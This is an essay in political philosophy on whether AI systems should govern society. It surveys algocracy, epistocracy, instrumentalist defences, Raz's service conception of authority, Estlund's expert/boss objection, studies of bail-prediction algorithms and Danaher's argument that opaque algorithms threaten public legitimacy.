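# The moral case against rule by AI: whether ethics alone should bar machines from governing society

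## What rule by AI means, and what makes an objection to it purely moral

Rule by AI means that artificial intelligence systems, rather than people, make most of a society's binding public decisions, from setting tax rates and regulations to deciding court cases and benefit claims. No country works this way, although governments already use AI for parts of the work, such as spotting likely tax evaders and assessing defendants for bail. Political philosophers study the full version because it isolates the question of whether anything would still be wrong with letting a machine govern if it governed better than people do.

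The nearest established term is algocracy. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses it for governance structured by computer algorithms, whether or not people supervise them. He took the word from the sociologist Aneesh, who compared algocracy with the older systems of markets, which steer people through prices, and bureaucracies, which steer them through laws and regulations. By Danaher's definition, a tax office that picks its audits by algorithm is already partly algocratic, so the term covers far more than rule by AI, which is the most extreme case. Other writers use "algocracy" more narrowly, for outright rule by algorithms. A related term is epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Sean Donahue's *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025) extends it to "AI epistocracy", which is rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly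 than any human or group of humans.

Danaher explicitly excludes computers that seize control of government and run it for their own ends. The moral question about rule by AI likewise concerns power that people hand over, since we can condemn a machine that took power by force as a usurper without any special theory of machines. The handover can be gradual. Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, warns of "AI creep", in which AI spreads slowly and almost unnoticed into one area of government after another and could end up in charge although nobody had planned it or voted for it.

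### Advising, deciding under override, deciding alone

How much power people have given up depends on the machine's role. The standard terms for these roles come from the debate over robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robots by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and fires only on command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Danaher applies this scheme to government, where each position has a fairly ordinary counterpart.

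AI may only advise the person who decides. An American judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial may consult a risk score from a program called COMPAS, but the judge makes the order. Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) point out in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that the company behind COMPAS still gained an influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. AI may also make decisions that humans can override. Danaher imagines a tax-enforcement system that continuously searches financial records and issues recommendations or even court summonses by itself, while officials choose whether to carry them out. Finally, AI may decide alone. A traffic signal that adjusts itself to the flow of cars legally requires a driver to stop, though no official approves that particular red light.

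These labels describe how a system is meant to work, and practice can differ, as a German credit case shows. SCHUFA, a private company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, named in the proceedings only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had arrived at her score, the company explained its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by statute. If SCHUFA only advised, it could say that it took no such decision.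 The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", and on that factual finding the court treated the score itself as the decision.

Human Rights Watch takes the same view of overrides. It counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even if a human can override it, when supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. So a human signature at the end of a process does not prove that humans rule. A society could in principle be ruled by AI with a person still in every office, if those people agreed with the AI out of habit.

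### Goals, policies and individual cases

Public decisions are also made at different levels. A society has to decide what it wants, for example how much economic loss it will accept to reduce deaths in a pandemic. It has to make policies that serve those goals, such as rules on testing or travel. And officials have to apply the policies to particular cases, by deciding whether a given traveller must quarantine or a given shop may open.

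AI could take over only one level. In the technocracy that Sætra describes, citizens or their politicians set society's fundamental values and direction, while AI works out the policies and puts them into effect. His model is the "AI Economist", a 2020 research system that devised tax policies that both raised productivity and reduced inequality in simulation. Theodore Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, imagines a much more ambitious system, an "algocrat" that reads everything anyone has ever digitised and governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. It knows what citizens prefer and judges which of their preferences deserve to count.

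The level matters because an objection may hold at one and fail at another. A defendant's claim to a hearing before another person, for example, has little bearing on who should set fuel duty. But the levels overlap. Stone and Mittelstadt give the case of software that predicts reoffending. Its settings include a choice about society's values, even though it looks like an administrative tool for applying rules. Someone has to decide how many harmless people it may wrongly flag in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and reasonable people disagree about that.

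### The magical decision box

Critics of AI in government often point to failures, such as a biased risk score, a benefit wrongly stopped, or a model that breaks down when circumstances change. Such complaints leave it unclear whether the critic objects to machines governing or only to machines governing badly. To separate the two, Sætra proposes a thought experiment in which a society discovers a decision-making box of unknown origin. People feed it information, goals and constraints, and it returns answers. Rigorous tests show that it significantly outperforms human experts at making policies that serve the goals it receives, and so far nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reaches its answers, even in retrospect. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

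The magical decision box's record takes error out of the dispute, and its unknown origin means it has no maker whose interests might colour its answers. Real AI does have makers, and Sætra concedes that putting it in power also, in a sense, puts in power the companies and individuals who build it, many of whom want to maximise profit. He deliberately keeps the box inscrutable because he wants an extreme case, one "rigged to trigger the alarms" of people who care about democracy, so that their objections appear at full strength. He concludes that an AI technocracy could meet those objections if humans kept control of society's goals and could step in when the system failed.

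The competence assumption is that the AI reaches better decisions than the available humans. It is made for the sake of argument, not as a forecast, and Sætra says his paper can count as "null and void" if AI never comes to play this role. An AI could satisfy the assumption while making many mistakes, as long as the humans in its place would have made more or worse ones.

Calling a machine's rule "better" requires a standard. For the box, society sets that standard by choosing the goals. If the goal is fewer road deaths, anyone can count the deaths. Lechterman's algocrat has no such check on it. If it disagrees with the citizens about how much growth to give up for equality, no trial run will show who is right. Assuming that it is competent at that level means assuming that questions of political value have correct answers and that the machine is good at finding them, which many people would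 refuse to grant even for argument's sake. Assuming that a machine is competent at the level of policy requires much less.

### Objections that better engineering would answer

An objection is contingent if it depends on some fact about the technology that could change, and in principle if it would stand however capable the technology became. Objections based on bias, mistakes and vulnerability to hacking are contingent. Lechterman sets bias aside by supposing that an algocrat which had read all the published work on algorithmic bias could allow for it in its own reasoning. That may be optimistic, but his point is that a case against rule by AI that rests on bias would fail once the bias was fixed. Contingent objections can still be excellent reasons to keep a particular system out of a particular ministry, since governments have to decide about the machines they have.

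Several recent writers make objections that are meant to hold even if AI improves. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, an article against AI judges, gives one that is "not contingent on them making mistakes". It argues that AI lacks a normative rationale for its rulings, and would still lack one if its rulings became indistinguishable from those of human judges. Donahue objects that rule by whoever is most likely to be correct denies a people the chance to build a record of moral achievement together, and he means this to hold however proficient the machines become. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) defends a "Non-Delegable Core" of governing decisions whose legitimacy depends on human authority, and denies that any technical improvement could remove the need for that authority.

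Authors do not always make clear whether an objection is purely moral or depends on how well the machine performs. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, since doing so requires an understanding of human intentions. This objection is about performance, though its wording suggests a permanent fact about machines, and it would not apply to a weapon that made the distinction as reliably as a good soldier. In the same report, Human Rights Watch also argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by such a weapon, an objection that better aim would not remove. Opacity is harder to classify; Danaher thinks that understandable systems are possible in principle but exceptionally difficult to secure in practice. A rough test is to put the magical decision box in the AI's place and see whether the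 objection remains.

An objection that passes this test is not necessarily decisive. Philosophers call a reason pro tanto when it has real weight but other considerations can outweigh it. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and a stranger collapses on the way, the right thing is to stay and help, though the promise still counts and you owe your friend an apology. A decisive ban rules out an act whatever the benefits, as many people think the ban on torture does. An objection in principle to rule by AI may be of either kind. It might establish only that something of value is lost each time a machine decides, which leaves open whether saving several thousand lives a year would make up for the loss.

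### Legitimacy, authority and results

Many of the objections that pass the test are claims about legitimacy. Danaher defines legitimacy as the property that coercive public decision-making must have to exercise power over people rightfully. It differs from authority, the standing to issue directives that others have a duty to follow, though the two usually occur together. A robber with a gun has neither, even if people obey him. Christoph Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, finds this idea in the biblical instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's, which imposes a duty to obey on the assumption that Caesar is not a robber.

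Majority opinion can neither prove nor refute the moral case against rule by AI. Lechterman reports a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. Such figures concern what Stone and Mittelstadt call "descriptive" legitimacy, meaning what the public believes about a power-holder. The moral case is about "normative" legitimacy, meaning whether the power-holder meets the moral conditions. The public can be wrong about that, as it was about Enron, which had a good reputation until its misconduct came out.

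Stone and Mittelstadt also separate legitimacy from skill. If you invest brilliantly and care about a friend who squanders money, you would run the friend's finances better than the friend does, but this "in no way entitles you" to run them. How well someone uses power, and to what ends, does not settle who may hold it. They add that good ends can sometimes justify an act by an illegitimate ruler. Apartheid South Africa had no right to govern, yet it was right to enforce the law against murder, even though the objection to who was enforcing it remained. On this account, illegitimacy is like a pro tanto reason, one that counts against an act but can be outweighed.

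Instrumentalists, who hold that good results alone justify a way of governing, reject the separation, at least for governments. Proceduralism holds that how people reach a decision matters to its legitimacy, whatever the result, and in its pure form it holds that nothing else matters. Danaher gives a counterexample to each pure view. If only results counted, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. Pure proceduralism would make a process legitimate if it respected everyone and let them take part, even when it plainly led to a terrible decision. He therefore prefers a mix of the two. An instrumentalist can reply that the witness's suffering is itself a bad result, and Danaher grants that the line between procedure and outcome is fuzzy. The reply works less well for wrongs that affect no one's welfare, such as secretly discarding one ballot in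 an election that it could not have swung.

Scholars also disagree about whether procedural standards apply to machines. Mikhail Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that the standards philosophers devised for human rulers apply less strongly to algorithms, because opaque government by humans violates obligations that an algorithm does not seem to have. None of this matters much to a consistent instrumentalist. Lechterman thinks they must regard handing political decisions over to an AI as a moral obligation once it governs better than humans and engineers have dealt with bias and hacking.

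## Instrumentalism: the argument that the better decision-maker should decide

The argument for letting a better machine govern is short. Sætra builds it from three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to work out what those values are.
2. The society should put into effect the policies that come out best by that standard.
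3. In certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies.

He draws the preliminary conclusion that AI should have the power to discover and enact policy.

The third premise assumes that AI is more competent only in certain areas, and an objection in principle has to work even if that assumption is true. The gap in the argument is that its second premise concerns what a society should enact, but not who should enact it. If a parliament asked an AI for the best tax schedule every year and always passed it unchanged, the best policy would become law each time and the parliament would still hold the power. To justify handing over the power itself, Sætra's argument needs another premise. This could be a claim that politicians would ignore or water down too much good advice, or a moral claim that being better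 at deciding gives one a right to decide.

The moral claim is as old as Plato. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, gives it modern examples: only qualified people may fly aeroplanes or perform root-canal surgery, so why should running the state be different? The philosopher David Estlund, who introduced the word "epistocracy", formulated the argument carefully in order to reject it. His opponent Jason Brennan sums up Estlund's version in *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians:

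1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of these answers than others, or find them more reliably.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them political authority over those who know less.

So those who know most should rule. If we replace the knowledgeable citizens with an AI, the second step becomes the competence assumption. Estlund accepts the first two steps but disputes the third. Anyone who believes sex discrimination is unjust already thinks politics has better and worse answers, and nearly everyone thinks some people judge such matters much worse than others.

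AI makes the argument stronger in one respect, because an AI belongs to no social class and has no family to favour. John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to the better educated. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund answers with the demographic objection, which is that educated people may share some other feature, such as the prejudices of their class or race, that cancels out the benefit of their education. Sætra groups such complaints under "technocrats are people, too" and thinks they lose some of their force when a computer replaces the technocrat, though he warns that human faults often reappear in algorithms.

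Aristotle raised a different difficulty that also applies to machines. As Estlund explains, even the wisest person in a city would usually decide better after deliberating with the next wisest than alone. So the wise few have to be wiser than any larger group that includes them, which is much harder than being wiser than everyone else. Aristotle made an exception for someone so wise that others had nothing to add. The competence assumption compares the AI only with the humans who would otherwise decide, so it leaves open whether an AI would be such an exception or would decide better with people's help.

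### Power belongs to those who use it well

The philosopher Richard Arneson gives the most direct defence of the third step in *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2004). A character in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle* says that things belong to the people who are good for them, and Arneson applies this to political power. He argues that you have a right to a share of power only so far as your having it produces the best consequences overall. On this view, nobles have no birthright to rule, which few people would now dispute, and ordinary citizens have no birthright to vote.

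In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), Arneson stresses that the choice of a political system is always comparative. An undemocratic government for Canada could be defended even if its results were miserable, as long as they were a bit better than those of any other system Canada could adopt. The same goes for an AI government.

Instrumentalists such as Arneson can count anything as a result, including rights and equality as well as efficiency. He imagines a leader without rivals who uses his power to keep everyone else on equal terms, and contrasts this with a democracy in which a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics. He thinks Northern Ireland came close to being such a democracy for parts of the twentieth century. The Catholics in his example can vote and speak freely, but this does little to help them. Someone who judges governments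 by how equal people are might reasonably prefer the leader.

Arneson himself supports democracy because he expects it to produce better results than the available alternatives. He doubts epistocracy because the abilities we can test, such as knowledge of public affairs and reasoning about means and ends, could be used for bad ends as easily as for good ones. A supporter of epistocracy needs a test of whether people are good at recognising justice, and Arneson says that "we do not have a clue" how to construct a neutral one. Tests of AI have the same limitation, which is a problem for Lechterman's algocrat but not for Sætra's technocracy, where people set the goals.

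Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues from the position of the people subject to a decision. He proposes a "competence principle" for high-stakes decisions that a body imposes on people by force. The principle, which the Oxford blog Practical Ethics quotes, holds that it is unjust to take away citizens' life, liberty or property, or significantly alter their prospects, through decisions that an incompetent or morally unreasonable body makes, or that any body makes in an incompetent and unreasonable way. Brennan's model is a jury. If jurors convict a man without following the evidence, they wrong him, even if 99 per cent of juries do their job properly.

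The principle explains why it is wrong to keep a bad human decision-maker in place out of sentiment. An official who stops a family's benefits because she cannot understand the rules wrongs that family, even though she is human. But the principle gives less support to rule by AI than it seems to, because it sets only a minimum standard, which a careful human judge can meet even if a machine would be somewhat more accurate. It also applies to each decision, so by the reasoning of the jury example, an AI's excellent record does not justify an absurd decision in an individual case.

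Brennan agrees with Estlund that knowing more does not entitle anyone to rule. He relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet", which holds that people's incompetence about politics can justify keeping them from power over others. This tenet gives a reason to remove bad rulers but, as he says, leaves open what would justify anyone in ruling. He gives a reason to choose the best decider over one who is merely good enough only when he adds that we ought to adopt epistocracy if some form of it turns out to perform better than democracy. That argument is again instrumentalist, and it depends on evidence about how the two systems perform.

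### The evidence from bail decisions

The best-known comparison of an algorithm with public officials concerns bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, 2018) studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had to decide whether to release each defendant before trial, and the law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from facts such as the charge and the defendant's age and criminal record, then compared its choices with the judges' in cases it had not seen.

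Nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court, so the researchers used the differences between judges to test the program. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and used the program to choose which of them to jail until the number jailed matched that of the stricter judges. Then they counted how many of the remaining defendants had missed their court dates. They estimated that, by using the program's rankings, courts could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no rise in failures to appear.

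These differences are large, and people can lose months of their lives to a mistaken decision. But the figures are estimates from a simulation, since no court handed its decisions to the program. Judges may also have had aims that the researchers could not see, such as keeping a parent at home with young children. If so, the program was better at a task that the judges were only partly trying to do. New York's law fixed the goal in advance, so the study comes close to Sætra's first premise, in which people choose the goal and the machine pursues it.

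A more recent study, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner, Melody Huang and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It reports a randomised trial in which a judge saw a computerised risk score in some cases and not in others. From the results, the researchers estimated that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they tested different tools. The risk score adds up points for a short list of facts, such as age and earlier failures to appear, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues used a program that learned its own patterns from hundreds of thousands of cases. Both studies used systems much weaker than the AI of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how current models would do. They do show that researchers can test the competence assumption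 one task at a time, provided that people agree on what counts as a mistake.

The evidence about policy is thinner. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' forecasts over many years, found no field in which they clearly beat even crude extrapolation. This reflects poorly on the experts, but predicting what a government will do is very different from knowing what it should do. Sætra mentions WeBuildAI, a project in which the people affected helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought it fairer. Sætra concedes that such examples are limited.

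### Joseph Raz and authority as a service

Even a large and well-tested advantage in decision-making would not prove that people have a duty to do what a machine decides. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, offers the most developed account of how such a duty could arise. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. He answers that a legitimate authority provides a service to the people it directs. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) sets out the conditions that an authority must meet.

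The central condition is the normal justification thesis, that someone has authority over you if you would better act on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by trying to work out what to do yourself. Rondel illustrates this with speed limits, an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. You have reason to drive both safely and quickly, and on an unfamiliar road you will probably balance the two better by obeying the sign than by guessing. Raz adds an independence condition, that getting the answer right on the matter in question must be more important than deciding for yourself. People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate, meaning that they can form a reliable belief that it meets the other conditions. Placani calls this knowability.

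Such an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that its subjects already have. Its directives then replace those reasons in its subjects' deliberation, instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz compares this to a court judgment, after which the parties may not reopen the case. An authority can therefore bind you even when it is wrong, because an order that you obeyed only when you agreed with it would not help you.

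### A vaccination order from a machine

Suppose measles is spreading in a city, and the AI that runs public health there orders every adult without proof of immunity to get vaccinated within ten days. One of them is a bus driver called Rosa. Does she have a duty to obey?

The order should rest mainly on reasons Rosa already has. She has an interest in not catching measles and a duty not to infect her passengers, some of whom are babies too young for the vaccine. If the AI had issued the order so that stock would be used before it expired, it would not be serving her in Raz's sense.

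The AI's competence matters to the normal justification thesis. To decide well on her own, Rosa would have to estimate how fast the disease is spreading, whether a childhood vaccination still protects her and how likely she is to suffer side effects. The AI has made these estimates with far more data than she could collect. If the competence assumption holds, she will very probably do better by following it. But an immunologist who tested her own blood last week might need no help. For Raz, the order could then bind Rosa but not the immunologist, whereas governments claim a more general authority.

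The independence condition is harder to meet. Placani illustrates it with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who does not care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board, but the condition may fail if deciding for herself is an important exercise of a member's autonomy. A fuel tax set by an AI would meet the condition fairly easily, because few people regard choosing the rate as an important part of running their own lives, and nobody can choose a rate just for herself. Vaccination is different, because many people think they should decide what goes into their own bodies, even if they decide badly. Perhaps the AI has the authority to keep unvaccinated drivers off the buses but not to order the injection, however much data it has. The same limit would apply to a human health minister, though, so it gives no reason to prefer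 the minister.

Finally, Rosa has to be able to know that the AI meets these conditions. She cannot follow its calculations, but she could look at its record in earlier outbreaks, much as people trust a vaccine without understanding immunology. (Whether she is also owed an explanation she can understand is a matter of publicity.) Placani doubts that the knowability condition is so easy to meet. A good record may justify Rosa only in acting *as if* the AI had authority, which is weaker than believing that it does. There may also be no common measure for the value of doing the right thing and the value of deciding for herself, in which case she cannot tell whether the independence condition holds. And "doing better" may be too vague a standard. If the campaign prevents a few serious infections but gives several thousand people a day of fever, it is unclear whether it has helped people to act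 on their reasons. Any authority faces these problems under Raz's account, and an AI with a long public record might give people better grounds for believing in its authority than most ministers could.

Viehoff (2016) draws a stronger conclusion in *Authority and Expertise*. Obeying an expert is meant to make up for your own unreliability, but it can't do that if you are no better at recognising the expert, or at working out what the expert requires of you, than at judging the matter itself. Viehoff thinks no expert could pass this test for political decisions in general in a society with many conflicting outlooks, because citizens either have no reason to follow experts or have reason to follow different ones.

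An AI could pass the service conception's test for some decisions, because people can often check results even when they could not have made the decision well themselves. Counting measles cases, for example, is much easier than planning a vaccination campaign. But if Rosa cannot trust her own judgment about how much liberty a city should give up to save a life, she would have to rely on that same judgment to tell whether the machine's was better. The service conception therefore supports a machine's authority most strongly where people have already set a measurable goal, and gives little support for letting the machine choose the goal.

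### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from knowing best to having the right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. He would object to rule by experts even if it improved everyone's health, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His first example is a doctor, who may know exactly what is wrong with your knee but whose right to operate on it comes mainly from your consent. In politics, expertise looks like a tempting substitute for consent because most people have never consented to the government that rules them.

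He supports this by requiring that any use of political power have a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A mistaken point of view can still be qualified. Suppose that one religion is true and has definite implications for law. If knowledge gave a right to rule, its followers should rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt it. Most of us would reject that, although by hypothesis the believers are right. But Estlund denies a veto to disqualified objectors, such as people who think their own race should rule the others, or someone who rejects an arrangement because it does not make him king.

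In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), published by Cato Unbound, Estlund used the requirement against the economist Bryan Caplan. He argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt that graduates or economists make better political decisions. He took no position on whether these doubts are correct, but argued that if reasonable people could have them, it is unjustified to expect everyone to accept a decision because economists made it.

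The competence assumption does not answer this objection, because the AI could be better without everyone being able to see that it is. But the objection is weaker against AI than against human experts in one way. Mill's scheme treats some citizens' judgment as worth more than their neighbours', and Estlund thinks that such "invidious comparisons" among citizens are always open to reasonable dispute. Rule by AI ranks no citizen above another. Sætra similarly writes that an AI technocracy would leave people "equally deprived" of a part in making policy.

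The strength of the objection depends on what the machine decides. If an AI has handled a dozen epidemics better than any ministry, and anyone can check the death counts, a citizen who still denies its skill at containing epidemics starts to seem unreasonable. But it seems reasonable people could always doubt that an AI knows how a society should balance liberty against safety. So Estlund's requirement is a principle about how rulers must justify their power, but whether it rules out a given machine depends partly on how much reasonable people still disagree about the machine's competence. If they all came to accept that competence as they accept a calculator's, the requirement would no longer rule the machine out.

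Estlund also thinks that results matter. He argues that if democracy were valuable only because it is fair, we could replace elections with coin tosses, which are equally fair and much cheaper. In his view, a democratic vote, like a jury trial, has moral force partly because it tends to do better than chance. He allows that some other procedure may be more accurate than democracy, but he wants the most accurate procedure that all qualified points of view can accept.

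Instrumentalists can challenge the line between qualified and disqualified views. Viehoff reports that critics doubt whether anyone can draw it in a principled way. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that even if someone can, Estlund's reply does not block every form of the argument for epistocracy. A more basic answer is that refusing a better decision-maker also harms people. Suppose an AI's measures would have saved two thousand people in an epidemic, but the city kept its human officials because some citizens reasonably doubted the machine. The families of the dead could reasonably reject that arrangement too. Brennan argues that if Estlund's requirement and the competence principle both hold, then letting everyone vote and restricting the vote are both unjust, for different reasons. We would have to choose the lesser injustice, and I see no reason why that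 must always be the less competent government.

 

### Advice, demands and offices

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz's normal justification thesis gives the wrong kind of reasons for authority. Raz discusses a financial expert who makes the right decision about selling shares in twenty per cent more cases than you do. You would be wise to follow the expert's advice, but if you ignore it and lose money, you have been foolish without wronging the expert. According to Darwall, people under an authority are also accountable for complying, so if you ignore a tax demand, you have to answer for it. Good guidance alone does not seem enough to turn advice into a demand.

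An instrumentalist can reply that Rosa owes her compliance to other people. If she refuses the vaccine and infects a baby on her bus, the baby's parents can hold her to account, even if the AI itself cannot be wronged. This reply works well for measles, where Rosa already had a duty to protect her passengers and the order only specified how. It works less well when an order creates a new duty, such as paying a particular rate of fuel tax by a particular date. The instrumentalist must then say that people owe it to each other to support whatever arrangement works best, which is close to the claim that Darwall thinks needs a separate argument.

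Coercion also needs its own justification. Raz's conditions might show that Rosa ought to treat the AI as an authority, but they wouldn't settle whether the city may fine her if she refuses. Viehoff separates the two questions and discusses only the duty to obey. Helping Rosa act on her own reasons is a rather weak justification for coercing her. The danger to her passengers is a stronger one, but it would justify the same fine if a human official had written the order.

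The instrumentalist's most promising move is to drop the claim that expertise creates authority. Viehoff distinguishes the view that people should obey experts because they are experts from the view that experts should fill offices whose authority has some other source. A central banker's decisions bind because the law gives them force, and they would bind equally if a less able person held the job. Ability is a reason to appoint one candidate over another. Viehoff doubts that experts have a claim to be appointed, but he accepts that voters and the designers of institutions may take expertise into account. A legislature could likewise create an office, define its powers and give it to an AI because the AI does the work best. If someone asked what made the machine boss, the answer would be the law, as it is for the central banker, unless something about a machine makes it unfit to hold the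 office however well it would do the job.

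## Publicity: whether people must be able to understand the reasons behind a decision

Publicity is the requirement that the reasons for a public decision be open and understandable to the people it binds. A central bank, for example, publishes the minutes of its meetings, and its governor has to explain interest rates to a legislature. An AI in the governor's place might set better rates but be unable to explain them. If no government can be legitimate without publicity, a machine whose reasons nobody can follow is unfit for office, however good its decisions are.

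### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The best-known argument of this kind is Danaher's. He modelled it on Estlund's treatment of epistocracy, and it runs as follows:

1. A legitimate decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to do either.
3. So reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

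Danaher separates this threat from the more familiar worry about privacy. A government could ask everyone's permission before it used their financial records, and still choose whom to investigate by a method that nobody understood.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. People have traditionally stocked warehouses by putting similar things together, so that anyone who knew the scheme could find a book or a kettle. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system gives each item a barcode and puts it wherever there is shelf space, so the warehouse wastes less and turns over its stock faster. But a worker filling an order cannot find anything unless the computer plots a route. The workers know what the system is for and may well approve of it, but no human could keep track of all the barcodes and free shelves. Danaher expects public decisions to go the same way. Governments would begin with systems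 that are fairly easy to follow and add others for good reasons, until people were living behind what the writer Evgeny Morozov calls "invisible barbed wire".

The warehouse example shows how dependence grows, but it is a poor illustration of why dependence might be wrong, because few people would have much of a complaint about not knowing why goods are shelved where they are. Danaher's moral point is clearer in his other example, a program that looks for tax evaders. He says that a state that coerces people has to respect them as moral equals, which means letting them examine and challenge the factors the program relies on. They don't need every detail of the code, but they need to know more than that the program picks out the people most likely to be cheating. For example, if the program selects a shopkeeper three years running, it might have picked her because she takes a lot of cash or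 because she has a foreign surname. She could fairly complain only about the use of her surname, but the general rationale wouldn't tell her which factor was used, since both are consistent with catching tax evaders.

The second premise may stop being true as technology changes, but Danaher sees three obstacles to building systems that people can understand. First, companies guard their methods as trade secrets, and governments guard theirs so that people cannot game them. Second, machine-learning programs work out their own rules from data, and often nobody can say exactly why they produce a given result. Third, programmers build each algorithm on top of others, so someone who understood one of them would still not understand what they did together. Legislators could remove the first obstacle by changing the law. The other two are harder to remove, partly because a program that people can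 interpret may perform less well.

### Why Danaher rejects both resistance and accommodation

Danaher doubts that it would be practical to stop using opaque systems, even if they threaten legitimacy, because the technology is everywhere and people barely notice it. He also thinks that stopping would have moral drawbacks. Tax agencies are short of staff, and a program that spots connections between financial records can recover money for public services. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudices. Zarsky suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who would rather be judged by people likely to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this, because programmers can build prejudices into software, but he thinks that careful design could make some automated procedures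 fairer than human ones.

Danaher's willingness to weigh these benefits suggests a milder reading of his first premise, as does his description of opacity as "just one moral mark against" such systems. On this reading, a government loses some legitimacy when people can't understand its decisions, and that loss is a reason against using the system that other reasons can outweigh. Taken literally, the premise would instead make understanding necessary for legitimacy, and then no amount of recovered tax could make an opaque procedure legitimate.

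The alternative to resistance is accommodation, which means keeping the algorithms and helping people keep up with them. Danaher considers four ways to do this. The first, human review, fails if the reviewers cannot understand what they are reviewing, and if only specialists can, citizens end up depending on them. The second is to improve people's thinking with drugs or implants, which Danaher had himself recommended in 2013. This might bring more people up to the level of the cleverest, but even the cleverest cannot understand a program that sorts through billions of records. The third is for citizens to watch the authorities in return, using cameras and sensors. Citizens would then have more data, but they still would not know how the algorithms used it.

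The last proposal is to pair each citizen with an algorithm, either through a personal AI assistant or, much more speculatively, by merging people with machines. Danaher compares the assistant to the teams of people and computers that were then playing the best chess. Strong players were too inclined to overrule the computer, so the top teams were not those whose human members understood chess best. He therefore fears that people with assistants would just defer to them. He adds that people who use a calculator get an answer without consciously understanding how it was reached. He thinks some combination of review and enhancement has the best chance, but doubts that it would come in time.

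Danaher may have dismissed the assistant too quickly. Unlike a calculator, a language model can answer questions, so it can explain a tax ruling in ordinary words and then explain it again more simply. Someone who keeps asking until the ruling makes sense has come to understand it herself, as a pupil does with a teacher, though she can't easily tell whether the explanation is true.

### How much an ordinary citizen has to understand

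Danaher's first premise comes from a tradition whose best-known modern representative is John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls started from the fact that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and how to live. He argued that, because they still exercise power over one another, they should justify its most important uses with reasons that the others could reasonably be expected to accept. He called this public reason. A minister who closes shops on Sundays because scripture forbids work on that day has not given citizens of other faiths a public reason. If she closes them so that shop workers get a day off, she has given one, even to people who think she is wrong. A machine that closes the shops and reports only that closing them scored highest in its model has given neither kind of reason.

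Public reason is less demanding than it may sound. Rawls applied it chiefly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, so it has little direct bearing on routine matters such as parking charges. He also allowed people to appeal to the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. A government can therefore defend a vaccination programme by citing the trials, even though most citizens could not follow the statistics. Those citizens can rely on the many people who do follow the statistics and would object if something were wrong. Nobody can follow the magical decision box's reasoning in this way. Its supporters can still offer its record as a reason, since anyone can understand the claim that "it has been right far more often than our experts". Danaher would reply that this shows people that the box works but gives them nothing to examine or dispute.

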